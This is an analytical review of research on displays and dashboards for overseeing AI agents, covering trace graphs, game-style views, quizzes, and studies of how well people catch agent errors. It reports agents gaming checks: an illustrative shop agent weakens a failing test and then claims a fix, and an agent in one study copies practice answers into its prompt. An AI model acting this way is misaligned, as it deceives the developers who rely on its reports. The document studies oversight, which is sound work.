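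*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws an agent's subtasks as a graph. The agent carries out scientific research and reports each subtask after finishing it. A second model, the monitor, turns each report into a node and decides which earlier nodes it depends on. A parser then rejects nodes with formal errors, such as a link to a parent that doesn't exist. Five experts tried the system on seven research tasks and judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links correct.

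These are good results, but they seem to cover only what appeared on the graph. If the agent never reported a step, the graph had no node for an expert to mark wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph depends on the agent reporting when it should, and that reports sometimes came late. When an agent began a new line of work after a long run, the monitor also sometimes attached it to the end of the previous one, so two independent experiments looked like consecutive steps.

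The experts rated the graph 4.29 out of 5 for usability on average, against 2.51 for reading the raw conversation, logs and code. The comparison is shaky because the same five people gave both ratings, and one of the scores for raw reading is 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, got only 2 for usability, although one with 21 nodes got 4. Gao and colleagues expect graphs with hundreds of nodes to need some way to collapse parts of them.

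### The same trace in four displays

The finished shop session might look like this as a table row, a card, a graph and a settler's route. All four drawings are invented, but the row imitates agent view, the graph imitates *Graph of Trace* and the route imitates Age of Agents. The detail that the settler goes to the library to read files is a guess.

```
TABLE ROW
Completed
  * free shipping bug   result: failure fixed, all 12 tests pass   1m

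CARD
+------------------------------------+
| Free shipping bug             DONE |
| Tests:          12 of 12 pass      |
| Files changed:  test_shipping.py   |
| Last action:    ran the tests      |
+------------------------------------+

GRAPH
Reproduce the failure (11 of 12 tests pass)
          |
Compare the test, the code and the policy
          |
Correct the free-shipping test
          |
Confirm the fix (12 of 12 tests pass)

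SETTLER'S ROUTE
castle -> mine -> library -> forge -> mine -> castle
```

The row shows that the session has finished and what the agent claims to have done. It takes two seconds to read, which matters to someone with a dozen sessions, but it shows none of the actions behind that claim.

The card has room for a list of changed files. If a developer asked for a bug fix and the list shows only a test, she has good reason to look closer. But she can't tell from the card whether the agent weakened a sound test or corrected a faulty one, which would be the right fix.

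The graph shows more of what happened, because it includes the agent comparing the test with the policy and then changing the test. It has no node for a change to shipping.py, but people don't easily notice a missing node. The word "correct" probably comes from the agent's own report. The link between the comparison and the edit also makes the edit look justified, although the policy contradicts it. If the developer clicked on the node, she would find test_shipping.py listed as its output.

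The settler's route shows the order in which the agent used its tools. The agent ran the tests again after the edit, which is useful to know because skipping that step would be somewhat suspicious. Otherwise, the route is the same as it would be for an honest fix.

None of the four shows the change from $50 to $60. The developer has to open the edit to see it. A small display could give her a reason to open it by putting the agent's claim, "fixed the free-shipping failure", beside the list of changed files, "changed test_shipping.py only". This wouldn't require much new software, since Alcala wrote in a reply to a reader that Tide Commander already tracks which files each agent has modified. The list should come from comparing the files before and after the session, because a log of the agent's editing tool would miss any change the agent made through the terminal.

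## Do visual displays help people understand what an agent did?

In most tests of these displays, people answer questions about the record of a finished run. They tend to find answers faster with a visual display than with a plain log, and often answer more accurately. There is much less evidence that a display helps people notice when an agent's work is wrong.

### How researchers measure understanding

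The simplest measure of understanding is a quiz scored for accuracy and speed. The questions determine what it tests. In the free-shipping example, where the agent weakened a test instead of fixing the shop's code, researchers could ask how many tests passed at the end, which file the agent edited, or whether a customer who spends exactly $50 now gets free shipping. The trace contains all three answers, but someone could get the first two right and still believe the bug was fixed.

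Finding errors is harder. Some researchers tell participants that a run failed and ask where it went wrong. Others show participants the agent's answer and ask whether it is correct. The second task is closer to the shop developer's situation, since nobody has told her that anything is wrong.

Researchers also ask people how the work felt. Many use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate several aspects of a task, including mental demand, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Some also ask about confidence. These ratings matter because people will stop using a display that tires them, but they are a poor guide to whether people understood what the agent did.

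*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In the study, 36 participants each did six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had missed it. After seeing their results, they were almost as confident in the second round.

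Time spent was a better sign of whether participants had fixed the fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded, so they had some idea of how hard they had checked but little idea of whether it had worked. Dissanayake and colleagues weren't comparing displays, but their results are a good reason to be wary when a new display makes people feel better informed.

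### A quiz about a pixel-art office

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a game-style interface. Its interface shows each agent at its own desk in a pixel-art office, with subagents as small figures beside it. The user starts a task by choosing an empty desk and typing a prompt. Opening a desk shows tabs that include a feed of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how it spent its time, its files and its terminal output. AgentGUI also has an automated manager that audits the agents' work, but the study's quiz didn't involve it.

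Eight people each studied two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced them. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. In some, the agent trained an image-recognition model, and in others it tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants had five minutes to explore each interface before answering 14 or 15 questions about the run, covering what the agent did overall, where the time went, what files it produced, what it did in the terminal and what went wrong. The questions included hints about where to look. Half the participants began with AgentGUI, and each run appeared equally often in both interfaces.

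Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They got 93% right with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, a difference of about two questions per quiz. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

Zhao and colleagues note that a low score of 50% with the dashboard affected the accuracy result. If that was one participant's score, the other seven averaged about 84% with the dashboard, which would leave AgentGUI roughly nine points ahead instead of 13.

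The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger, since participants were faster with AgentGUI on all five types of question. They saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). Both interfaces contained the information needed, but dashboard users had to work out how the agent had spent its time from the times on the messages. AgentGUI showed this in a chart, which any plain dashboard could add.

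The quiz compared two whole interfaces, so it can't isolate the effect of the office. The office probably contributed little, because each quiz covered a single run and the answers were in the tabs.

The office is mainly meant to show which agent is doing what when many are running, and the quiz didn't test this. A fairer test would give some participants the same tabs, but with a plain list of sessions instead of the desks.

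In one of the runs, the agent broke its instructions by copying the answers to its practice questions into the prompt it was writing. The prompt then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Someone could correctly look up which files the agent had made and how long it had taken without noticing that it had cheated.

### What a test with eight people can prove

Zhao and colleagues used a statistical test suited to small groups. For each of the eight participants, they subtracted the average for one interface from the average for the other. If the choice of interface didn't matter, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of these that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one. A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce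 an average difference that large.

The real arrangement and the one with every sign reversed always count towards that share, so the p-value can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008, even if all eight people were ten times faster with one interface.

The published p-value for speed on the questions about time was 0.008, the minimum possible, so all eight participants must have been faster with AgentGUI. For speed overall it was 0.023, or 6/256. If two people had been slower with AgentGUI, at least 8 of the 256 arrangements would have counted towards the p-value, so only one person can have been slower, and by a smaller margin than six of the others were faster. The speed advantage was therefore consistent within this group, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and rather uniform.

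The results for particular types of question are less reliable. There are five types, each with a speed test and an accuracy test, so there are ten chances of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The p-value can't get that low with eight people, however large the effect is, but it could with nine, where the smallest possible p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004.

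### A branching diagram in place of a log

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 experienced users of coding agents. They wanted to see how an agent had divided up a task and which tools it had used, but they doubted agents' summaries of their own work, which often give no evidence for the agents' claims.

Yan and colleagues then built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a path of connected nodes, one for each action, with no characters or scenery. Each node's icon shows the type of action, its size shows how long the action took, and failed actions are red. If the user goes back and redirects the agent, the new attempt appears as a branch.

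In a test of the diagram, 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real coding session. The questions covered what the agent was doing, where an error was and what had caused it. Each person saw five excerpts as diagrams and five as the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the coding agent on which VibeTrace runs. They got 95% right with the diagrams and 76% with the terminal output, and took 44.0 seconds per question with the diagrams instead of 99.7.

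This is stronger evidence than the AgentGUI quiz, but the task was easier than real use. The researchers had already picked out the part of the session that mattered, and the multiple-choice answers suggested what to look for. The red nodes mark only failed actions, so the edit that weakened the shop's test, which went through without an error, would presumably look like any other edit.

People also still had to read text to find out what had gone wrong. In a later trial, one user asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. Three red nodes in the diagram alerted him to a problem, but the first marked a search tool's usage limit, which turned out to be harmless. He learned the real cause, that the agent had no tool for writing files, from the summary at the end of the run.

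*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a text explanation helps without a diagram. Its 20 participants each studied three failed runs. They had only the raw trace for one, the trace and a chatbot's explanation for another, and a package of diagram, structured explanation and recommended fixes for the third. The ten participants with technical jobs identified the cause 42% of the time with the trace alone, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% with the package. The chatbot's text-only explanation therefore accounted for 26 points of the 47-point improvement. The other 21 could have come from the diagram, the better explanation or the recommendations. Eighteen of the 20 participants praised the diagrams without prompting, but people can't easily tell which part of a package helped them.

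If the text matters this much, it has to be accurate. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can mark a requirement as met only if it cites a specific event in the trace. It then writes its explanation from the resulting report. Human judges found these explanations more faithful to the trace than those from a model simply asked to explain it. This would address some of the doubts raised by Yan and colleagues' interviewees. However, the system doesn't judge whether the agent's final answer is correct, and the trace strongly supports the shop agent's claim that all 12 tests pass.

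### Finding the fault in a failed run

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AGDebugger, a tool for developers who build teams of agents. The tool lists the messages that the agents send each other and lets the developer rewind to any message, change it and run the team again. An overview beside the list shows each message as a coloured block and starts a new column after each rewind.

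Six people used the tool to diagnose two runs that had ended in a wrong answer. They used the full tool for one run and a version without the overview or the ability to rewind for the other. They knew the right answer to both. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with either version, but five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages and rewind.

They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes on each run reading before they began trying changes. The logs were 6,368 and 7,230 words long, which would take an average adult 27 and 30 minutes to read. The overview could help them move around the log, but they still had to read the messages to learn what had gone wrong.

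In a second study, eight other people had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. They rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1, but they were often unsure whether their changes had made any difference, partly because a model can respond differently each time it runs. People can evidently like a tool a lot without feeling confident about what the agents are doing.

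*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a similar tool, which summarises each event in a sentence and shows how the code changed after each tool call. Six people used it and six used ordinary logs. Median scores on 14 questions about one run were close, at 67% with the tool and 64% with the logs, but the people with the tool rated their own performance significantly better.

People using the tool did do better at finding bugs in the software that ran the agents, with 6 correct diagnoses out of 10, compared with 2 out of 12 for people using the logs. *AgentStepper* reports this difference as statistically significant for each of the two bugs, which is hard to accept. For each bug, three of five people succeeded with the tool and one of six with the logs, and a difference at least that large in the tool's favour would occur by chance about one time in five.

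The reason for the improvement is more convincing than the numbers. In one run, a tool call reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code. The false report also appeared in the log, but AgentStepper showed that the code had not changed. The shop's developer needed the same before-and-after comparison.

Higher confidence can also be justified. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that sorts the log of a team of agents into plans, actions and individual operations, and marks which ones failed. Twelve developers found an average of 3.67 failures in 20 minutes with the tool, compared with 2.25 using a chronological log, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. They also agreed more about what had failed. Three people examined each run in each format, and 58% of the failures were found by all three with the tool, compared with 20% with the log. The tool may have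 made real failures easier to see, or its markings may have drawn everyone's attention to the same places. The developers also knew from the start that the run had failed.

### When nobody says whether the answer is right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who didn't know whether the agent had succeeded.

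In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short written account with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative.

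Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and searched for the right thing, but leave out the detail the agent got wrong. Game-style displays usually show even less of each step. In the shop example, the settler's route looked just as sensible.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. Their judgments were correct 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace.

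The table breaks down these results. The numbers of cases are calculated from the published percentages and averages, and confidence is rated from 1 to 7.

| Agent's answer | Participant's verdict | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 cases, confidence 3.54 | 13 cases, confidence 4.23 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 cases, confidence 3.64 | 11 cases, confidence 4.82 |
| Right | Right | 22 cases, confidence 5.05 | 24 cases, confidence 4.71 |
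| Right | Wrong | 2 cases, confidence 1.50 | None |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

The new interface also made participants' confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so doubt was a useful sign of an error. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. The sample is small, and the increase in confidence about missed errors could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, but an increase is worrying in a tool meant to help people catch mistakes.

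Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the checklist were partly responsible. They had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly said it had met. An automated version would have the same problem if it relied on what the agent said. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

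### From finished runs to live ones

Studies of finished runs test something people commonly do. Yan and colleagues interviewed users and found that most reviewed an agent's work after it had finished, while others followed the steps only when a task was ambiguous or risky. The eight experts who later tried VibeTrace looked up the parts of a run they had questions about rather than watching continuously.

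Watching live is harder because the viewer doesn't know how the run will end. In one run from the AgentGUI quiz, the agent copied the practice answers into its prompt and left them there. In another, the agent started to do the same but caught itself and rewrote the prompt. Anyone reading the finished traces can tell the two runs apart, but someone who saw only the copying would have to decide whether to interrupt without knowing whether the agent was about to correct itself.

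A quiz about a finished run doesn't test whether a person would have stepped in at a good moment. *When to Intervene?* (2026) focuses on this question of timing. For 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that browse the web and use office software, it records when each error began, whether the agent showed signs of recognising it and whether it recovered.

Poor results from tests on finished runs probably carry over to live monitoring better than good results do. People who miss an error when they have the whole trace and have been asked to judge the answer will probably also miss it when glancing at a moving display. A high quiz score shows that people can find information when they look for it, but a live display must also draw their attention to it.

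People watching live sometimes catch things that a later review would miss. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, an assumption that affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

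## Does an overview of several agents make someone a better supervisor?

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, their dashboard for coding agents, with 16 developers supervising live sessions. The developers finished more work with it, ran more agents at once and felt better informed about them. But they didn't feel much more in control or much more successful at correcting agents, and they didn't trust the code much more. Supervisors have to keep work moving and judge its quality, and ParallelPilot seems to have helped mainly with the first.

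### Five practices and a tool

The design came from the earlier interviews with 14 heavy users of parallel sessions. Long and colleagues sorted these developers' habits into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT, and built support for each one.

| Practice | What developers did by hand | What ParallelPilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Broke goals into small tasks and wrote down what each agent needed to know | Proposes which agent does which task, and in what order |
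| Isolate | Split the work so that agents didn't edit the same files | Warns about tasks that share a file and gives each agent its own copy of the project |
| Log | Kept text files of decisions and results | Records every session and summarises it |
| Observe | Arranged windows across one or more screens | Shows each task as a card under "done", "running now" or "next" |
| Triage (decide which session to deal with first) | Watched for spinning icons to stop | Highlights sessions that have stalled, hit an error, asked a question or reported finishing |

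Planning and isolating happen mostly before the agents start. The developer pastes in tickets, which are short descriptions of jobs, and attaches the code. A model then looks for tasks that need another task's result and tasks that would change the same file. It draws these links as a graph and lays the tasks out on a timeline, which the developer can rearrange herself or by asking a chatbot.

In the online shop from the AgentCraft example, this view should show that the discount and receipt tasks both need pricing.py, and schedule them one after the other. AgentCraft's map would show the overlap only once both agents were working in the file. Running the tasks in order wouldn't guarantee correct totals, but the second agent would start from the first agent's finished code.

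Once the agents are running, the logger keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length account of its decisions and progress, and a one-line summary for its card. Another model checks the logs for signs of trouble. The developer can click a card to open that agent's terminal, where she answers questions and makes corrections as she would without ParallelPilot.

A card for a finished task turns green, but it moves to the "done" column only after the developer accepts the work. This is a sensible precaution, although she still has to check the work.

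### The experiment

Each participant worked on two small apps, a dating service and a shop, using ParallelPilot for one and not the other. Half used ParallelPilot first, and each app appeared equally often with and without it. Without it, participants used GitHub's Copilot, the coding agent ParallelPilot runs on, and could still open several sessions, take notes and ask for a plan.

Participants had six tickets and a 20-minute limit for each app. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two were a pair in which one depended on the other, and two were independent. Participants did not have to review the code or merge the agents' work. All 16 had run parallel sessions before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced.

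The table gives averages, apart from the count of people who finished. Ratings are from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
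| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Found it an effort to keep track of agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Redirected agents successfully | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt confident about steering agents | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |
| Felt confident delegating without watching closely | 4.06 | 4.63 |

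### More tickets, but how many more?

Participants completed a ticket about every 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and every 3.7 minutes without it, an increase in speed of 63%. However, individual results varied widely. Without ParallelPilot, eight people finished all six tickets. The published figures imply that the whole group completed 67, so the other eight people completed only 19 between them, or about 2.4 each. With ParallelPilot, only two people did not finish all six.

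The six to eight people who finished everything both times gained less. Their average time fell from 15.87 minutes to 12.43, making them about 28% faster. Much of the 63% therefore comes from helping people who would otherwise have fallen well behind. That help is valuable, but a developer who already copes with three sessions would probably see a gain closer to 28%.

The six-ticket limit may hide part of the benefit, since 14 people completed all six tickets with ParallelPilot. However, the measure of completion was generous. Long and colleagues checked that the code contained the changes participants reported, but they didn't score its quality, so six faulty features would have counted as much as six good ones.

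The increase in the number of agents is also hard to interpret, because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three agents, and people who accepted it would have run three whether or not they could have managed more. Participants said they would be comfortable supervising 4.00 agents on average with ParallelPilot in future, compared with 2.56 without it, but they made this prediction after 20 minutes of use, on tasks that didn't require them to read the code.

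### Better informed about what?

Awareness ratings rose most for things the dashboard shows directly, such as whether an agent has stopped and how much of the plan is finished. Participants' sense of what each agent was working on improved by only about one point, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Long and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard clearly helped with perception, but there is less evidence that it helped with comprehension.

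These ratings measure how aware people felt. The researchers didn't pause sessions to ask people what an agent was doing and check their answers, as the quiz studies did with finished runs. People also can't reliably rate how often they miss things, because they may never find out. The time agents spent waiting for answers would have been a more direct measure, but the results don't include it. Still, a blinking card beside the terminals probably helps people notice questions at least a little.

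None of the five ratings for control, steering and trust changed significantly. All five averages rose, but each by less than 0.6 of a point, while the rating for noticing when agents needed attention rose by more than 2.5 points. With 16 people, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit to control, steering or trust. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

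Participants worked for the same company as the researchers and knew which tool was new, so they may have rated it generously. That would probably have raised all the ratings, including those for control. The gap between the awareness and control ratings is therefore more convincing than the high awareness ratings themselves.

### The plan or the display?

ParallelPilot combines planning help, separate copies of the project, automatic notes and a live dashboard. Participants also watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using it, but got no equivalent training for the other session. The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, though there are some clues.

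Long and colleagues compared each person's improvement in ratings with their gains in output. People whose planning and coordination ratings rose most also tended to gain most in tickets completed (a correlation of 0.55) and speed (0.62). Larger improvements in monitoring ratings went with a stronger feeling of efficiency (also 0.62) but had no significant link to output. With so few people, any correlation below about 0.5 would not have been significant, so the analysis may have missed an effect of monitoring.

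Participants' later behavior also suggests that planning mattered. Six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, by asking Copilot which tasks would touch the same files and which had to come first. This would have reduced ParallelPilot's measured advantage. It also means that some of the benefit came from a habit that people can pick up in one short session and keep without a special display.

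The tickets favoured a tool that plans, because each app contained one shared file and one chain of dependent tasks, the problems ParallelPilot's planner looks for. These problems are realistic, since 14 of the 16 participants said they had run into overlapping or conflicting edits in their own work. But a developer with six unrelated jobs would have less use for the planner.

Participants liked the dashboard best, rating its usefulness at 6.88 out of 7, compared with 6.63 for the planning view and 5.09 for the logs. One said the most satisfying feature was seeing all three agents report completion. The people who finished everything both times saved more time after launching their first agent (2.17 minutes) than before (1.27 minutes). That could be because they responded faster with the dashboard, or because a better plan left less to sort out later.

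A fairer test of the display would give everyone the same plan but show the dashboard to only half of them. Until someone runs that test, the 63% is poor evidence for a strategy-game map, because such a map resembles ParallelPilot's dashboard more than its planner.

### Does tracking by hand keep knowledge fresh?

In interviews after the experiment, some participants gave a possible reason why they felt no more in control. Without ParallelPilot, they said, they had to keep opening sessions to work out what each agent had done, which was tedious but refreshed their memory of the work. With the dashboard they did this less often, so they knew less when they had to step in.

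One participant described it as "giving up my internal representation". Another compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who pays attention to goals and loses touch with the details. A third noticed that they tended to keep moving through the plan instead of asking follow-up questions. One of the two people who didn't prefer ParallelPilot said they ended up thinking less hard.

Air traffic controllers faced a similar question when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace their paper flight strips. Each strip carried up to 31 pieces of information about one flight, and controllers wrote on the strips and rearranged them as traffic changed. *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) describes a warning from V. D. Hopkin, who wrote about automation in air traffic control. Hopkin argued that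 people remember what they do themselves better than what someone else does for them. A controller who pushes a strip out of line would therefore more easily remember why that flight needs attention, and might lose this benefit if a computer managed the strips.

Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested the idea on 20 instructors at the FAA's academy, using a realistic simulator. Half worked normally. The other half had flight strips that showed only four pieces of information, and they weren't allowed to write on or move the strips.

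The researchers paused the simulation after 16 minutes and asked the controllers to mark the aircraft on a blank map. The group with fixed strips placed 44% of the aircraft with the right call sign, compared with 30% for the group that worked normally. This difference could be due to chance, but Hopkin's argument predicts that the group with fixed strips would do worse. That group also remembered to grant more of the requests they had had to postpone. When both groups drew the flight paths they expected, the group with fixed strips foresaw 80% of the turns they later ordered, compared with 52% for the other group.

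The one warning sign came from a separate simulation, where the group with fixed strips had about one more route change left to make at the end, so they may have been slower to act. Vortac and colleagues took this seriously because even a small decline matters in air traffic control, but they noted that the fixed strips were new to the controllers.

Albright and colleagues then took the strips away altogether from 20 working controllers in Atlanta, who also did a session with strips for comparison. Without strips, the controllers performed as well and reported no more work, but they looked up flight plans more often and took longer to grant pilots' requests. The delay may have come partly from losing the information on the strips and partly from no longer being able to handle them.

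Both experiments suggest that people can give up much of their record-keeping without losing track of the work. If so, developers probably don't need to write their own notes or watch for spinning icons to know what their agents are doing. But the controllers still spoke to every pilot and gave every instruction. A developer with a dashboard may start an agent and have no contact with it until a green card appears, and the experiments with flight strips can't show that this is harmless.

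Laboratory work on memory also supports the participants' explanation. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They had to switch between the original and the copy, which were never visible together. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open. These students looked at it less often and relied more on memory, which made them less efficient at copying, but they did better on a surprise test of the arrangements afterwards.

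A dashboard resembles the version without the delay, because people can always look up the answer. But in another experiment with the same task, the researchers made some students rely on the original as much as possible but warned them about the memory test. These students almost completely avoided the loss, which suggests that the convenience did most harm when people had no reason to remember.

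The developers in the ParallelPilot experiment had little reason to remember the code because they would not have to review it. A developer who expects to defend every change to a colleague might use the same dashboard and still take in the details. This guess is based on a task that used pictures of household objects, but it would be easy to test by telling half the participants in advance that they would have to explain the code.

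Lost familiarity may not be needed to explain the results for control. ParallelPilot shows people when to step in, but they still type corrections into the same terminal and get no extra help in judging the agent's approach, so there is no strong reason to expect them to correct agents better. They also had about one more agent to look after, so each agent may have received less attention even if the dashboard did not affect their memory.

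Tracking by hand also didn't give people much control to lose. Without ParallelPilot, they rated their control at 3.94, just below the midpoint of the scale. If a loss of familiarity had cancelled out a benefit, the people who saved the most effort on tracking should have gained the least control. Long and colleagues could check this with the ratings they already have.

### How much should an overview hide?

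If the participants are right, a designer can't simply keep removing effort from supervision, because some of that effort is how the developer learns what the agents have built. The rest is waste, such as opening five windows to find the one with a question. The two are hard to separate because they often happen in the same visit to a session.

Long and colleagues suggest giving developers a quick way to get from a card back to the code and the decisions behind it. They also suggest varying the detail with the task, since changing a database's structure deserves a closer look than fixing a typo. In the shop, a card for the login page might need only a status and a summary. A card for anything that changes prices could show the edits and prompt the developer to open them before the card moves to "done".

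This would slow her down a little, and she might start clicking through without reading. But it would return her attention to the work when she has to make a decision, which seems more useful than making her look for spinning icons all afternoon.

### Overviews in longer use

Twenty minutes is too short to show what happens when the novelty wears off or when a developer returns to a session the next day. Long and colleagues say that the short sessions probably made it easier to remember what each agent was doing. Two other projects followed people for longer, but neither compared working with a dashboard to working without one.

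*Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (2026), by Kitano, Carlson and colleagues, describes a dashboard they built for people overseeing three AI research agents and used for six weeks. According to Long and colleagues, running the agents in parallel made oversight more of a burden, and users couldn't manage the amount of information. Kitano and colleagues responded by sorting the agents' traces into categories. Three agents is typical for the developers in the earlier interviews, so even that number is evidently hard to oversee if the dashboard shows too much of what the agents produce.

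The other project, *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a single agent with many conversations to keep track of. The agent organises seminars by emailing possible speakers, following up and filling the available dates. Its dashboard shows which dates are filled, a calendar and the history of messages with each person. Tao Long led both this project and ParallelPilot.

Two PhD students used DoubleAgents for three real events, over 4, 7 and 12 days, inviting 6 to 11 speakers to each. One could check progress without searching his inbox. The other said it saved her a lot of time, and she borrowed the dashboard's colours for her own spreadsheets. The later ParallelPilot paper cites these deployments as evidence that this kind of support reduces review and saves time, but nobody measured the time saved.

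The organisers also approved every action before the agent took it, and each had spent at least two hours practising with simulated speakers. A person can realistically read a few dozen emails in full and approve each one. Approving every action would be much harder with three coding agents that each act about every half a minute.

In a laboratory study of DoubleAgents, ten participants organised simulated seminars on two consecutive days, and some began to rely on an overview. After the first day, one planned to spend less time reading replies one by one and to check the message history at the side instead. Another felt able to skim because the agent stopped and asked when something unusual came up.

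Those interruptions did catch some mistakes. One participant skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled, until a warning showed that it wasn't. In a separate test with 100 scenarios, the detector behind the warnings correctly classified 93% of messages. That is a good result, but people who read less because of the warnings will depend on the detector to catch problems in what they don't read.

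Participants became more willing to let the agent send most kinds of email without asking them first. They remained reluctant to let it ask a speaker for clarification, because it would have to recognise what was missing and ask the right question. Since everyone used DoubleAgents on both days, some of their increased comfort may have come from practice rather than the dashboard.

Developers can also reduce their need for an overview by giving agents less to do at a time. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. Most worked for technology companies that could afford plenty of agent use, and 12 worked for the same company. With small tasks, however, someone has to divide up the work and check many separate results, and developers lose some of the appeal of an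 agent that can work alone for hours.

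## How many agents can one person direct, and do strategy games show the way?

Fan-out is the number of agents or robots that one person can keep usefully at work. Robotics researchers were measuring it in the early 2000s, when a typical robot could work alone for a while before it got stuck and needed help. Coding agents today are roughly the same, so the researchers' formula can be used to estimate how much a strategy-game interface could help. In the most ambitious of the later experiments, one person in a virtual-reality headset commanded about 100 robots.

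### The formula

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into an estimate that simplifies to:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a developer's attention. During those 12 minutes she can deal with four other agents, so her fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. Five agents would take up all her time, and the formula doesn't allow for breaks or for two agents needing her at once.

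Real agents may need attention sooner. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, one request kept an agent busy for 4.3 minutes on average. If each request also needed three minutes of attention, fan-out (the number of agents one person can direct) would be about 2.4. That is close to the two to four sessions that most of Long and colleagues' interviewees ran, and to the peaks of two to three agents in the ParallelPilot experiment. The match may be a coincidence, because the three minutes is a guess.

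Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the result as an upper bound for robots that are identical and independent. Independent robots can't do each other's jobs, and one robot's performance doesn't affect another's. The discount and receipt agents in the online shop aren't independent, because both edit pricing.py. When the developer visits one, she should also check how it has affected the other's work, which makes the visit longer. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can run alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others, so one agent that needs frequent attention can limit the whole team.

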